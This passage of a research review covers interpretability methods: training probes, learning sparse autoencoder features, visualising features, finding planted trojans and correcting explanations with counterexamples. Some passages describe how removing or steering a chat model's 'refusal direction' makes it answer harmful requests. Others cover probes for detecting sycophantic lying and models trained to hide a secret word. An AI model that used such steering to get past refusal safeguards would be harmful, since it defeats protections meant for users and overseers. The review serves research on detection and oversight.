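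Training on a broad sample doesn't guarantee that a probe will work on a new task. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) reports that truthfulness probes generally fail to transfer to new tasks, though transfer works better between some pairs of tasks than others. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, probes trained on other kinds of statement failed to detect sycophantic lying, in which a model tells users what they want to hear, but probes trained on all the kinds together did well on each. Broad data are most dependable when they include the kinds of example that the probe will be used on.

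*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) shows how much it can matter when the training data lack one kind of example. Its probes detect requests for help with cyberattacks. One probe, trained only on short conversations, missed 87.9% of the attack requests in very long prompts. When the training data included long prompts, it missed 1.3%. Its miss rate for attacks spread over several turns fell only from 35.9% to 29.3%, so the new data helped mostly with long prompts.

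Training on long prompts also cost 22 times as much. Another probe design, trained on short conversations alone, missed only 3.0% of the long attacks. Kramár and colleagues conclude that broad generalisation requires both a suitable probe design and diverse training data. They didn't vary diversity while keeping everything else fixed, so their results don't show how much diversity contributes.

### Who wrote the examples?

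The same kind of example can also come from different sources. Checkervarty cites a 2026 study by Kirch and colleagues on off-policy data, meaning responses that the monitored model didn't write. They found that the effect of the generation method varied greatly between behaviours and was largest for those defined by the intent behind a response rather than its surface form.

Checkervarty's comparison of real and generated conversations suggests a limit that more data can't remove. With real conversations of the matching kind, the learning curves approached an AUROC of 0.99 to 1.00. With generated ones, the median levels they approached were 0.95 for high-stakes situations, 0.96 for harmful replies and 0.84 for instruction following. Better prompts could raise the level by up to 0.23 on one test set, but they barely changed the half-gain size as long as they described the right kind of conversation.

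No single model generated the best data for every task. On instruction following, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's data gave the best probe at 590 examples, but at 80 examples Llama-3.3-70B's data were better by 0.08. Llama's data were the worst for harmful replies at almost every size. Combining data from all four models helped with high-stakes situations, made little difference for harmful replies, and often hurt on instruction following. Using more generating models is therefore a poor substitute for varying the content. Failing states from a simulator could have the same problem as generated conversations. If the simulator renders a failure unrealistically, finding thousands more won't train a probe to recognize real failures.

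### Adding examples that the probe gets wrong

Checkervarty then tested adversarial data directly. Each probe's training set started with 50 generated conversations. In each of ten rounds, an automated adversary supplied conversations that the current probe misclassified. Checkervarty added 10 to 60 of these to the training set, each with a lightly edited copy belonging to the opposite class, and trained a new probe on all the data collected so far.

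Each of the four generating models was used in two versions of the experiment, for eight runs per concept. The adversary was given only the concept in one version, and in the other it was also given a description of the kinds of conversation in the tests. The table compares the average AUROC of these runs with that of the broad datasets of 590 examples, whose prompts included the same description.

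| Concept | Starting probe | After ten rounds, concept only | After ten rounds, with description | Average broad set | Best broad set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows instruction | 0.742 | 0.785 | 0.867 | 0.841 | 0.932 |
| High-stakes | 0.850 | 0.859 | 0.902 | 0.933 | 0.948 |
| Harmful reply | 0.876 | 0.888 | 0.878 | 0.891 | 0.907 |

The headline gains of 0.12 for instruction following, 0.05 for high-stakes situations and less than 0.01 for harmful replies come from the version with the description. Without the description, the gains were about 0.04, 0.01 and 0.01, respectively. No run of either version ended above the best broad set for its concept.

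Comparing the average adversarial run with the best of four broad sets is a little unfair, since a researcher may not know in advance which generating model will do best. For instruction following, the average adversarial run with the description beat the average broad set with only about 250 examples. Much of that advantage comes from one generating model, whose broad set reached only 0.710 while the other three averaged 0.884. Adversarial data therefore helped when the broad dataset was weak but did not improve on a good one.

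Progress was also uneven. In the high-stakes runs without the description, the average rose to 0.887 after one round and then fell to 0.859. The harmful-reply probes dropped from 0.876 to about 0.84 in the first round before recovering. Stopping at the best round would give larger gains, but choosing that round by its test score would exaggerate the benefit.

Even the 0.04 gain on instruction following calls for some caution, because two batches of similar data can evidently differ in AUROC by almost as much. The 50 starting conversations gave an average AUROC of 0.742, but the separate sets of 590 conversations that the same models wrote without a description averaged only 0.71.

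Checkervarty also pooled the misclassified examples from several runs and compared the resulting probes with ones trained on the starting data alone. For high-stakes situations, examples pooled from three runs without the description lowered AUROC by 0.12. For instruction following, examples from runs with the description raised AUROC by 0.10 when taken from one run but by only 0.04 when pooled from three. The pooled comparisons used larger and more varied starting data, which left fewer gaps for the adversarial examples to fill.

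### Earlier trials with human adversaries

Researchers had already run similar experiments on whole language models, using adversarial examples written by people. *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety* (2019) compared 3,000 adversarial with 3,000 ordinary examples of offensive language. The adversarial examples used fewer words from a list of offensive terms and relied more on context and figurative language. The two methods therefore produced examples that differed in kind as well as difficulty.

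Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues made a more careful comparison in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering* (2021). They randomly assigned workers to write questions about short Wikipedia passages while trying to fool the language model BERT, while trying to fool another model called ELECTRA, or without a model. Everyone saw passages from the same pool and received the same base pay, with a bonus for each question that fooled a model.

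For each passage with at least one successful question, the researchers built three training sets of equal size: one of questions that fooled the model, one of randomly selected questions from workers trying to fool it, and one of ordinary questions. Comparing the sets separates the effect of trying to fool a model from the effect of succeeding. The table shows how often a third model, RoBERTa, gave exactly the right answer after training on each of the sets built with BERT as the model to fool.

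| Test set | Questions that fooled BERT | Random questions from the same workers | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier adversarial questions written against BERT | 30.2% | 31.3% | 20.0% |
| DROP, also collected adversarially | 34.1% | 38.1% | 24.4% |
| NewsQA | 33.8% | 39.5% | 44.0% |
| TriviaQA | 37.0% | 43.3% | 47.0% |

Training on adversarial questions made the model better at other adversarial questions but usually worse at ordinary ones. When Kaushik and colleagues trained BERT itself, training on ordinary questions gave significantly better results on 9 of 12 outside datasets. Training on random questions also usually gave better results than training on questions that had fooled the model, on both adversarial and ordinary tests.

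Workers who wrote questions to fool BERT avoided the kinds it answered well, which made their questions narrower. A sample of questions that fooled BERT contained 50 beginning with "when", compared with 148 in an equally large sample of ordinary questions. Wrong answer keys are another possible problem, because a model that answers such a question correctly appears to have been fooled. The researchers had other workers check only about 20% of the questions, so the ones that fooled BERT may contain more of these mistakes. Counterexamples checked against an exact specification don't have the answer-key problem, but they can still be narrow.

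Kaushik and colleagues collected one round of data. Wallace, Williams and colleagues collected 20 rounds in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (2021). Workers wrote sentences about ten passages, and a model decided whether each sentence followed from its passage. One group wrote without a model, one wrote against a fixed model, and one wrote against a model that was trained on the new data after every round.

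For the first four rounds, the ordinary data gave the best results. By round 20, the model trained on data from the updated version made 26% fewer errors than the one trained on ordinary data. Experts wrote the test sentences without trying to fool a model, so the improvement wasn't just better preparation for adversarial questions. But the tests used the same ten passages as the training data, and on two outside datasets all the models did about equally well.

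The data from the updated version also had more varied vocabulary and less repetition than the ordinary data. As the model learned to handle one kind of sentence, workers had to find another. Wallace and colleagues found that the sentences were longer and more complex too, so their experiment can't separate the benefit of variety from the benefit of difficulty.

These results may not carry over to probes. Fine-tuning changes the whole language model, and narrow data can make it worse at things it used to do. Training a probe leaves the model unchanged, although the probe itself can still learn the wrong direction from unusual data. In a standard logistic probe, each example changes the weights in proportion to

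(p − y) · a

where a is the activation vector, y is the correct label (0 or 1), and p is the probability the probe gives to label 1. A positive example with p = 0.05 pulls on the weights 19 times as hard as one with p = 0.95 if their activations are equally large. A few dozen misclassified examples can therefore have a large influence, for better or worse. This makes narrow selection a risk for probes as well, although their data needs are far smaller than the 11,000 questions in the BERT training sets.

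### Gaps in coverage or hard examples?

Adversarial examples could help because they include kinds of example that the training data lack, or because difficult examples are more informative than easy ones. The first explanation is best supported for instruction following, the concept with the lowest transfer between kinds and the largest adversarial gain. The adversary's examples fooled the probe in both versions of the experiment, but the gain was about three times as large when the adversary was given a description of the kinds of conversation in the tests. Adding the same description to the prompts for the broad datasets, without any search for errors, raised the AUROC by 0.14 to 0.18 for three of the four generating models.

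For high-stakes situations, the transfer score of 0.98 means the kinds in the detailed data almost fully substitute for each other, so a missing kind can't explain much. The training conversations still had to resemble the tests in some way. Thirty examples written with the description gave an average AUROC of 0.88, about the same as 590 written without it. Adversarial examples again helped mainly in the version with the description, and the pooled examples from the other version made the probe worse. These results fit a broader form of the coverage explanation, in which the starting data miss something that all the test conversations share, and give little support to the idea that difficulty itself helps.

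The results on harmful replies are the clearest evidence that hard examples don't necessarily make better training data. The adversary found errors in every round, but training on them made almost no difference. Most of the remaining shortfall was on one test set of ordinary chatbot conversations and red-teaming attempts. Training on prompts that another language model wrote after reading examples from that set raised the score there from at most 0.81 to between 0.87 and 0.92, so the adversary's examples lacked something this set required.

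The three gains rank in the same order as the room for improvement. The best broad set beat the starting probe by 0.19 for instruction following, 0.10 for high-stakes situations and 0.03 for harmful replies. The gains don't follow the transfer scores exactly, because harmful replies transferred less well than high-stakes situations but gained less. With only three concepts, the match between gains and room for improvement could be a coincidence. The edited twins also complicate the comparison, because contrasting pairs may help a probe whether or not it got the original example wrong.

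A better test would control for the kind of example. Researchers could take equal numbers of misclassified and correctly classified examples of each kind, give both sets the same sort of twins, and compare the resulting probes. If the misclassified examples still produced better probes, difficulty itself would have some value.

The probe misclassified all of these adversarial conversations, whereas a model checker or fuzzer finds states where the policy fails. Such states may be easy for a probe to recognise, but narrow coverage should have a similar effect. In the tests by Kang and colleagues, MDPFuzz found more crashes of a driving agent than random testing did, but fewer kinds. If probes transfer between kinds of crash as poorly as they do between kinds of instruction failure, the smaller but more varied set from random testing could train a better crash detector. A researcher could check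 this by training a probe on one group of crashes and testing it on the others, with passing states in both the training and test sets.

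## Which inputs are best for discovering features?

A probe can only detect a property that a researcher has already labelled, such as whether a run ended in a crash. Researchers who don't yet know what causes a failure need a method that suggests candidate features without labels, such as a sparse autoencoder. The autoencoder learns its features from one set of inputs, and researchers then work out what each feature means by looking at the inputs that activate it, which may come from a different dataset. The evidence supports using targeted data to learn features, but it is more mixed on using targeted data to interpret them.

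### Why a rare concept may get no feature

A sparse autoencoder approximates an activation vector x as a weighted sum of directions:

x̂ = b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) · dᵢ

Each direction dᵢ is a feature, fᵢ(x) is how strongly it is active, and b is a constant. The researcher fixes the number of features in advance. In one common version, training then minimises the average over the dataset of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ · (number of active features)

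The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second keeps the list of active features short.

Because training minimises the average error, the value of a feature depends on how often it is useful as well as how much it helps. Suppose there is room for one more feature. One candidate would reduce the error by 0.1 on one input in 100, and another would reduce it by 10 on one input in a million. The average reductions are 0.001 and 0.00001, so training favours the first, although the second reduces the error 100 times as much where it applies. If a researcher added failing states until the second was useful on one input in 1,000, its average reduction would be 0.01 and training would favour it instead.

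Large autoencoders have this problem too. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby, 2025) cites an example from Templeton and colleagues' study of the language model Claude 3 Sonnet. The model could list every London borough, but a 34-million-feature autoencoder had features for only about 60% of them.

### The refusal direction

In *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) ran an early test of how much the training data matter. They checked whether sparse autoencoders would find the "refusal direction", which Arditi and colleagues had already identified as the difference between a chat model's mean activations on harmful and harmless instructions. Removing this direction makes the model answer requests that it would otherwise refuse. Kissane and colleagues trained two autoencoders on the same layer of a small chat model, Qwen 1.5 0.5B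 Chat. Each had 32,768 features and was trained on 400 million tokens (words or parts of words), one using The Pile and the other a collection of chatbot conversations.

The Pile autoencoder needed more than 32 features to reconstruct the refusal direction better than the chat autoencoder did with one. Two of the chat autoencoder's three most important features for this direction were active at the end of harmful requests, and the third at the end of harmless ones. One of the Pile autoencoder's top three was active on line breaks, often in text about chemistry. The Pile feature closest to the refusal direction was often active on words such as "bomb". Kissane and colleagues suggest that harmful instructions are too rare in The Pile to get their own feature, while general mentions of harm are common.

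This was hard to see from explained variance, a standard quality score that measures the share of the variation in activations an autoencoder reproduces. On chat data, the score was 81% for the chat autoencoder and 75% for the Pile one. A researcher who saw only these figures might have considered the Pile autoencoder good enough.

Kissane and colleagues trained only one autoencoder on each dataset, which matters because chance affects which features an autoencoder learns. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) varied only the random starting weights of an autoencoder with 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, and just 30% of the features were shared between runs. However, Kissane and colleagues got a similar result from a second pair of autoencoders, trained on the version of Qwen without chat training. The one trained on chat data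 reconstructed the refusal direction better than the Pile autoencoder trained on the chat model itself. The dataset's effect is therefore unlikely to be an accident of one run, but researchers who find a "new" feature after adding failing states should check that it doesn't also appear when they retrain on the old data with different starting weights.

### Training on a narrow domain

O'Neill and colleagues went further and trained autoencoders only on medical questions and answers, using activations from two Gemma-2 models. These autoencoders explained 15 to 20% more variance than GemmaScope, a public set of autoencoders trained on general text. Their features included infectious mononucleosis and the hair cells of the ear, while the GemmaScope features they list for medical text include the word "often" and the articles "a" and "an". Descriptions of both kinds of feature predicted well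 where the features would be active, so the general features were meaningful but less useful for studying medicine.

The size of the gain is uncertain. Training used 49 million of the dataset's roughly 50 million tokens, which left little for testing on unseen text. Different teams also trained the two sets of autoencoders, so the data may not account for the whole difference.

A narrow autoencoder can also lose features that a general one has. Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025), in *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting*, avoid this by leaving the general autoencoder unchanged and training a small second one on its errors:

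e = x − x̂

The second autoencoder predicts e from x, and the two outputs are added together. The table shows the explained variance for Qwen-2.5-7B before and after adding 1,024 features for each specialised domain.

| Text | General autoencoder | With added features |
|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 0.571 | 0.716 |
| Russian | 0.455 | 0.725 |
| United Nations debates | 0.693 | 0.774 |
| General web text | 0.719 | 0.717–0.719 |

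For a Llama model whose autoencoder already handled Russian better, the score rose only from 0.657 to 0.713, so the added features helped most where the first autoencoder had missed most. Retraining the whole Qwen autoencoder on the debates gave a higher score on them, 0.850, but its score on general text fell to 0.515. For failing states, the second autoencoder also has the advantage that its features are a short list of what the general autoencoder missed. Some of these features may still be unrelated to the failure, since the second autoencoder also learns anything else unusual about the new data.

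### Starting from a few examples

Koriagin and colleagues used a billion tokens for each domain, far more than a search for failures is likely to supply. Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024), in *Decoding Dark Matter*, started with about 9,200 tokens of physics text. They used these to retrieve 13.9 million tokens of related text from a general corpus, then continued training a general autoencoder on the retrieved text. Its features covered more of the rare physics terms than those of an autoencoder that continued training on the whole corpus.

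Retrieving text by meaning worked better than retrieving it by keywords, especially on a test set of physics instructions in a different format. Training repeatedly on the original 9,200 tokens helped on similar text but hurt on the instructions, probably because the autoencoder learned the format of the examples. A few hundred counterexamples from one fuzzer could cause the same problem, so they may be more useful as a starting point for collecting related states than as the whole training set.

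Muhamed and colleagues also changed the training objective so that badly reconstructed inputs count for more. They replaced the average loss with

L_t = (1/t) · log( (1/N) Σᵢ exp(t · Lᵢ) )

where Lᵢ is the loss on input i and t controls the emphasis. Suppose four inputs have losses of 1, 1, 1 and 5. The ordinary average is 2, and each input has a quarter of the weight. With t = 1, the new loss is about 3.7 and the worst input has 95% of the weight. As t grows, the loss approaches 5, the loss on the worst input alone. This made the autoencoder better at detecting rare concepts but gave less precise control over individual ones. It would also give great weight to a corrupted or impossible state, so it is safer with failures that someone has replayed and checked.

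Researchers tested specialised autoencoders by trying to stop a classifier from using gender to guess people's professions. Accuracy for the worst-affected group was 12.5% higher than with general autoencoders. But the researchers chose which features to remove using data in which gender and profession were unrelated, and someone investigating an unknown fault wouldn't have such data.

### Letting the data set the number of features

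*Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Rumbelow, 2026) adds features as needed instead of fixing their number in advance. The method processes activations one at a time. Each activation joins the region of the nearest stored example if it is close enough, and otherwise becomes the first example of a new region. An unusual activation can therefore get its own region, however rare it is.

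The method can only find a failure that appears in the data. It stops when a whole batch, typically about 16,000 activations, adds no new region. A failure that occurs once in a million inputs would probably not appear in ordinary text before then, so a search for failures still helps.

This approach also works with small datasets. Rumbelow used 1,176 harmful and 1,176 benign prompts to compare Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B before and after the training that teaches them to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. At the layers that separated the prompts best, 99% of the harmful prompts in Gemma and 100% in Llama fell in regions with no benign prompts. These regions affect what the models do. Moving activations away from the harmful regions and towards the benign ones made Gemma answer 28 of 32 harmful prompts and Llama answer 29.

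Other results are harder to judge. On a benchmark of 500 concepts, the best region for each concept averaged an AUROC of 0.937, compared with 0.911 for the best sparse autoencoder feature. But a classifier trained only on word counts scored 0.931, so the benchmark hardly tests whether a method has found anything inside the network. In 19 of 21 models that had learned to hide a secret word, Rumbelow also found new regions whose contents related to the word. However, the secret words were already known, which makes a connection easier to see.

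The regions also depend on the order of the data. When Rumbelow shuffled it, regions with many similar members tended to reappear, while those with few or dissimilar members were less stable. A rare failure is likely to produce a small region, so a researcher should shuffle the data several times before interpreting that region.

These methods may not be the best choice if the researcher only wants to detect a known failure. *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks*, by Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, compared sparse autoencoder features with ordinary probes for detecting harmful requests. The probes were almost perfect, even on new kinds of jailbreak (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals). Classifiers that used about 20 features did well on familiar jailbreaks but noticeably worse on new ones, and single features couldn't fit the training data. If a specification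 already labels the failing states, a probe will usually detect them better than features will. Features are more useful for suggesting causes that aren't in the specification.

### Reading a feature from natural or synthetic images

As the BERT neurons showed, the inputs that activate a unit or feature most can suggest different meanings in different corpora. For image networks, researchers can avoid choosing a corpus by starting from random noise and repeatedly adjusting the pixels to increase the activation a(x):

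x* = argmax a(x)

The result is a synthetic image that shows what activates the unit most. This search resembles the search for an adversarial example, but it maximises the unit's activation instead of the error.

In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested whether images that strongly activate a unit help people understand a network. Participants saw nine such images for a unit in an image classifier and nine that activated it very little, then chose which of two new photographs would activate it strongly. They were right 92% of the time when the examples were natural photographs and 82% when they were synthetic images. Without examples, they did little better than the 50% expected from guessing. They also reached correct answers about 3.7 seconds faster with natural photographs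 than with synthetic images.

A second experiment with 23 people gave a larger gap, 72% against 91%. Experts did no better than other participants. Earlier researchers had picked out some units' synthetic images as especially clear, but those units were not significantly easier than random ones.

The test favoured natural images in one respect, because participants also had to judge natural photographs. Borowski and colleagues argue that this is appropriate, since people mostly want to know how a network handles natural inputs. But researchers who study failures may have a different aim, and natural examples can't reveal a failure on something that no photograph in the dataset contains.

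### Finding planted flaws

Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) created this situation deliberately in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*. They trained an image classifier to make 12 specific mistakes, known as trojans. A small patch, such as a smiley face, triggered four of them, and a visual style, such as the texture of elephant skin, triggered another four. An ordinary object triggered the other four, so the classifier labelled a picture containing a fork, for example, as a "cicada". Nine methods then generated images meant to reveal each trigger, with no access to data that contained it. For each method, 100 people looked at the images and tried to pick the trigger from eight options.

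The best single method reached 49%, compared with 12.5% for guessing, but none generally helped people recognise the style triggers. The more successful methods mostly came from research on adversarial attacks. *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools* (2021) introduced one of them, which adjusts the internal values of an image generator until it produces a patch that causes the mistake. Because the patch comes from an image generator, it is more likely to contain recognisable shapes than a patch made by adjusting pixels directly.

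Casper and colleagues also combined synthetic and natural images, partly because of Borowski's results. Their method generates an adversarial patch, looks for natural images that produce similar activations, and keeps those that fool the network when pasted into another picture. The search points to the weakness, and the natural images make it easier for a person to describe. The method was among the best in the test.

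In the competition that followed, entrants had to identify four more triggers, which the organisers kept secret. *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) reports that two of the five entries found all four, and that one of these also set a new record on the original benchmark. Both successful entries compared the faulty network with a normal one. One generated adversarial patches and checked how the two networks' predictions differed, while the other looked for concepts that affected only the faulty network. Five entries are too few to show that this comparison explains their success, but it serves the same purpose as a matched control, which is to remove features unrelated to the fault.

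Finding an ordinary failure is likely to be harder than finding a planted one, because training on planted mistakes tends to create an unusually strong link between trigger and output. The methods also searched for a specific wrong answer, which a researcher looking for unknown faults wouldn't know in advance.

In *NeuroInspect*, Ju, Park and Lee (2023) start with images that the network has misclassified. For each image, they look for the smallest change to the last layer of features that would produce the right answer. Neurons that need a large change in many of these images are the likely causes of the errors, and only these need interpreting. Ju and colleagues then generate synthetic images that activate each neuron while also resembling a particular class. For one neuron, these images revealed a response to spiders that the researchers couldn't recognise in the natural images that activated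 it most. So failing inputs can be useful for choosing which features to study, even if other inputs are better for interpreting them.

### Superposition and adversarial examples

An adversarial patch with a recognisable object can point to a feature. Many adversarial examples instead contain tiny changes that look like noise, and researchers disagree about whether these reveal features. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) argues that these examples work by exploiting overlaps between features.

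Superposition means that a network represents more features than it has dimensions. The directions then can't all be at right angles, so one active feature slightly affects the apparent strength of others. If feature i has strength aᵢ, it adds

aᵢ · (dᵢ · dⱼ)

to the apparent strength of feature j. Suppose 100 features each overlap with a "cat" feature by 0.1, and the network ignores any cat signal below 0.5. An ordinary picture activates three of them at strength 1, which adds 0.3 and has no effect. An attacker who activates all 100 at a strength of only 0.1 adds 1.0, and the network detects a cat. The cat feature becomes active without anything catlike in the image, and the cause is spread over 100 features that have nothing to do with cats.

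Gorton and Lewis offer four lines of evidence:

1. Superposition could explain several known facts about adversarial examples, such as why the changes look like noise and why networks trained to resist them are easier to interpret.
2. In small networks that compress 100 features into 20 units, making the features rarer increased superposition, and the networks became more vulnerable to attack.
3. Training these small networks to resist attacks reduced superposition. The overlap between features in ordinary networks was about twice that in resistant ones.
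4. In ResNet18, an image classifier, sparse autoencoders reconstructed the activations more accurately when the network had been trained to resist attacks, which suggests less superposition.

The second and third results are the strongest, because Gorton and Lewis changed one property and measured the other. But vulnerability dropped temporarily when features settled into opposite pairs, so it doesn't depend only on the amount of superposition. The ResNet18 result is less direct, because nobody can yet measure superposition in a real network. Activations that vary along fewer directions would also be easier to reconstruct, even if their features overlapped just as much.

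Gorton and Lewis also counted active features. In the last stage of ResNet18, clean images activated 126 features on average, images from a weaker, one-step attack activated 128, and images from a strong attack activated 351. The increase under the strong attack fits their account, but it may also occur because the autoencoder needs many features to describe unfamiliar activations.

Ilyas and colleagues had instead proposed in 2019 that adversarial examples use patterns that predict the right class but are easy to disturb. They altered images to make a network choose a wrong class, labelled the images with that class, and trained a new network on them. The new network learned to classify unaltered images correctly, so the alterations must have contained useful information about the classes. Gorton and Lewis accept this result but argue that the attacks combine useful features that interfere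 with each other.

If Ilyas and colleagues are right, an adversarial state can reveal a real feature that people would otherwise overlook. If superposition is the main cause instead, comparing adversarial and clean states may produce a long list of weakly active features, most of them irrelevant to the wrong answer. One way to tell is to check whether the features an attack activates also predict the wrong class in unaltered images. Fragile but real features should, while features that merely overlap with the relevant direction may not.

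### When a search adds features and when it adds noise

This problem affects some counterexamples much more than others. A 224-by-224 colour image has 150,528 values, so a gradient search can easily activate many features slightly. The taxi has ten inputs, most of which can take only a few values. A state with a passenger and five units of fuel is ordinary, so a feature that is active there probably reflects something the network also uses elsewhere. Verification doesn't distinguish these cases, because a tiny change to an image can also cause a real misclassification.

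States found by search are therefore most likely to add features when the failure involves a recognisable situation that is rare in the original data, as harmful instructions were in The Pile. The risk of adding noise is highest when the search can adjust many inputs by small amounts. There may also be too few useful failures to train an autoencoder. At 100 steps each, the 164 crashes that MDPFuzz found for one driving agent would supply about 16,400 states, while the smallest language-model training set described above had millions of tokens. An autoencoder for a small policy network probably needs less data, and a simulator can generate more states like the ones that failed.

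None of these studies trained an autoencoder on verified counterexamples. A direct test could keep a general autoencoder fixed and train two small additions on its reconstruction errors, one using failing states and the other using an equal number of matched passing states. Each addition would be trained several times from different random starting points. Features that appear repeatedly in the first addition but not in the second would be good candidates for patching. If they are also active in failures found by a different search method, they are less likely to be artifacts of the original search.

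## Can counterexamples to an explanation be used to correct it?

An input that refutes a proposed feature or circuit may also help a researcher correct it, as GPT-2's errors did for the indirect-object circuit. Computer scientists have a general procedure for making such corrections, but researchers have so far applied only parts of it to the inside of neural networks.

### Propose, check, revise

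The procedure is called counterexample-guided inductive synthesis, and its inventors used it to write programs automatically. In the original version, which *A Theory of Formal Synthesis via Inductive Learning* (2015) describes, an algorithm fills the gaps in a partial program until it behaves like a reference program. To correct an explanation, a researcher can use the network as the reference program:

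```
inputs ← a few starting inputs
repeat:
    E ← an explanation that matches the network on all of inputs
    if there is no such E: stop, no explanation of this kind fits
    x ← an input on which E and the network disagree
    if no x turns up: stop and return E
    add x to inputs
```

The made-up taxi fragment turns back when it has a passenger and fewer than seven units of fuel. Suppose a researcher doesn't know this and tries to describe its behaviour with a simple rule:

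| Round | Proposed rule: the taxi turns back if ... | Input that refutes the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (never) | Passenger, 5 units: it turns back |
| 2 | fuel is below 6 | No passenger, 5 units: it drives on |
| 3 | it has a passenger and fuel is below 6 | Passenger, 6 units: it turns back |
| 4 | it has a passenger and fuel is below 7 | None |

The fragment has only 22 possible states (11 fuel levels, with or without a passenger), so a program can check the last rule in all of them. Only one of these states distinguishes the third rule from the fourth, and three states drawn at random would include it 14% of the time.

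If the researcher had considered only rules about fuel, the loop would have stopped after the second round without an answer, because at five units the taxi's behaviour depends on whether it has a passenger. That result would also be useful, since it would show that the explanation needs another variable.

### What stopping proves

A complete verifier, given enough time, either finds a disagreement or proves there is none in the region under study. If the loop ends with such a proof, the explanation matches the network throughout that region, within the tolerance the researcher allowed. The proposed explanations can come from anywhere, even guesses. *Automated and Sound Synthesis of Lyapunov Functions with SMT Solvers* (2020) points out that the guarantee comes from the verifier, not from the part of the program that proposes candidates.

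If a fuzzer or a gradient search replaces the verifier, stopping shows only that the search found no more counterexamples. If 3,000 independent random inputs produce no disagreement, the researcher can be 95% confident that the explanation is wrong on fewer than about one in 1,000 inputs from the same distribution. A directed search doesn't support even this estimate, because it doesn't sample inputs in proportion to how often they occur.

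If there are finitely many candidates, the loop always ends, as *Satisfiability-Based Methods for Reactive Synthesis from Safety Specifications* (2016) notes for problems with yes-or-no variables. Each disagreement permanently rules out the current candidate, because later candidates must match the network on every stored input. The loop can still take a long time, since even a network with 34 neurons has about 17 billion (2³⁴) possible circuits.

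Even a proof that an explanation agrees with the network doesn't show that it describes the network's mechanism. The taxi rule would be just as accurate for a network that had memorised the right action for each of the 22 states. A circuit is a stronger explanation in this respect because it consists of the network's own components.

### How a counterexample shows what to change

The theory of these corrections is clearest for explanations in terms of input features. Suppose a different taxi turns back if it has a passenger and either its fuel is low or its destination is far away. In the current state, all three conditions hold. One minimal explanation of its decision is "passenger and low fuel", because those two features together make the taxi turn back whatever the distance, and neither is enough on its own.

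Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020), in *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations*, compare such explanations with minimal sets of features that could reverse the decision if their values changed. The taxi has two of each:

| Features that guarantee the decision | Features that could reverse it |
|---|---|
| Passenger, fuel | Passenger |
| Passenger, distance | Fuel, distance |

Every set on the left shares a feature with every set on the right. An explanation that left out both fuel and distance, for example, wouldn't guarantee the decision, because changing those two features could reverse it. Ignatiev and colleagues prove that each column determines the other. The sets in one column are the minimal hitting sets of the other column, meaning that each contains at least one feature from every set in the other column, and no longer would if any of its features were removed. A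 feature that can reverse the decision alone, such as the passenger, therefore belongs to every explanation, as *Towards Formal XAI* (2022) also notes.

This relationship, or duality, lets a program work out how to correct an explanation:

1. It proposes that no features matter and the taxi always turns back. The same state without a passenger refutes this, so the explanation must include the passenger.
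2. It proposes "passenger". A state with a passenger, plenty of fuel and a nearby destination refutes this, so the explanation must also include fuel or distance.
3. It proposes "passenger and low fuel", and the verifier finds no counterexample.

In each round, the program proposes the smallest set of features that includes at least one from every counterexample so far. Once a proposal passes the check, no smaller explanation can exist, because any explanation must include at least one feature from each of those counterexamples.

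In 2019, Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva used a similar loop in *On Relating Explanations and Adversarial Examples* to find explanations that don't depend on a particular input. They tested it on small neural networks that distinguish two handwritten digits. For an image of a 5, they allowed 20 pixels to be either black or white and kept the others fixed. The program found 20 explanations, each a single black pixel that was enough to guarantee the answer "5", and one counterexample, in which all 20 pixels are white.

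Counterexamples can also expose an irrelevant detail that a classifier depends on. In the 2020 study, Ignatiev and colleagues trained a classifier made of decision trees to tell real handwritten digits from computer-generated ones. For a real 6, changing a single pixel near the edge of the image was often enough to reverse the classifier's answer. The generated images tended to have a few grey pixels there, and the classifier had learned to rely on them.

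The method takes a lot of computation, because every round needs a verifier and the number of explanations can grow exponentially. This is why the neural-network test allowed so few pixels to vary.

### Comparing a circuit with its model

Hadad and colleagues apply related ideas to circuits, treating a network's components as the features. They check that a circuit stays within the tolerance δ of its model. Because a verifier normally analyses one network at a time, they combine a copy of the circuit and the full model into a single network that gives both the same input. For a classifier with ten classes, the combined network has 20 outputs, and the verifier checks whether the two scores for the correct class differ by at most δ throughout the region.

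This first test varies the input and holds the components outside the circuit at fixed values such as zero. A second test varies those outside values. The circuit receives a fixed image x, the full network receives any image z in the region, and the components outside the circuit take the values they have in the full network's run on z. The circuit's output must stay within δ of the full network's output on x. This is equivalent to patching from every image in the region at once. A third test combines the first two, with three networks side by side.

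To find a circuit, Hadad and colleagues start with the whole network and consider its components one at a time. They remove a component if the verifier proves that the circuit would still pass without it, and keep it otherwise. A counterexample only prevents one removal. The algorithm doesn't store it, use it in later checks or use it to choose what to change, so this is not the full loop.

Storing the violating inputs could save time. A program could first test each proposed removal on them, which takes a fraction of a second, and run the verifier only if none of them rules the removal out.

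### Four kinds of minimal circuit

A verifier can prove that a circuit matches its model, but the circuit may still contain more than it needs. Hadad and colleagues illustrate this with a small network that has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each either 0 or 1. Its six components are

v₁ = x₂,  v₂ = v₃ = x₁,  v₄ = v₅ = x₁ ⊕ x₂,  v₆ = 0

The symbol ⊕ stands for XOR, which gives 1 if an odd number of its inputs are 1. The network's output is the XOR of all six components. Equal components cancel, so the output is always x₂. Removing a component means setting it to 0.

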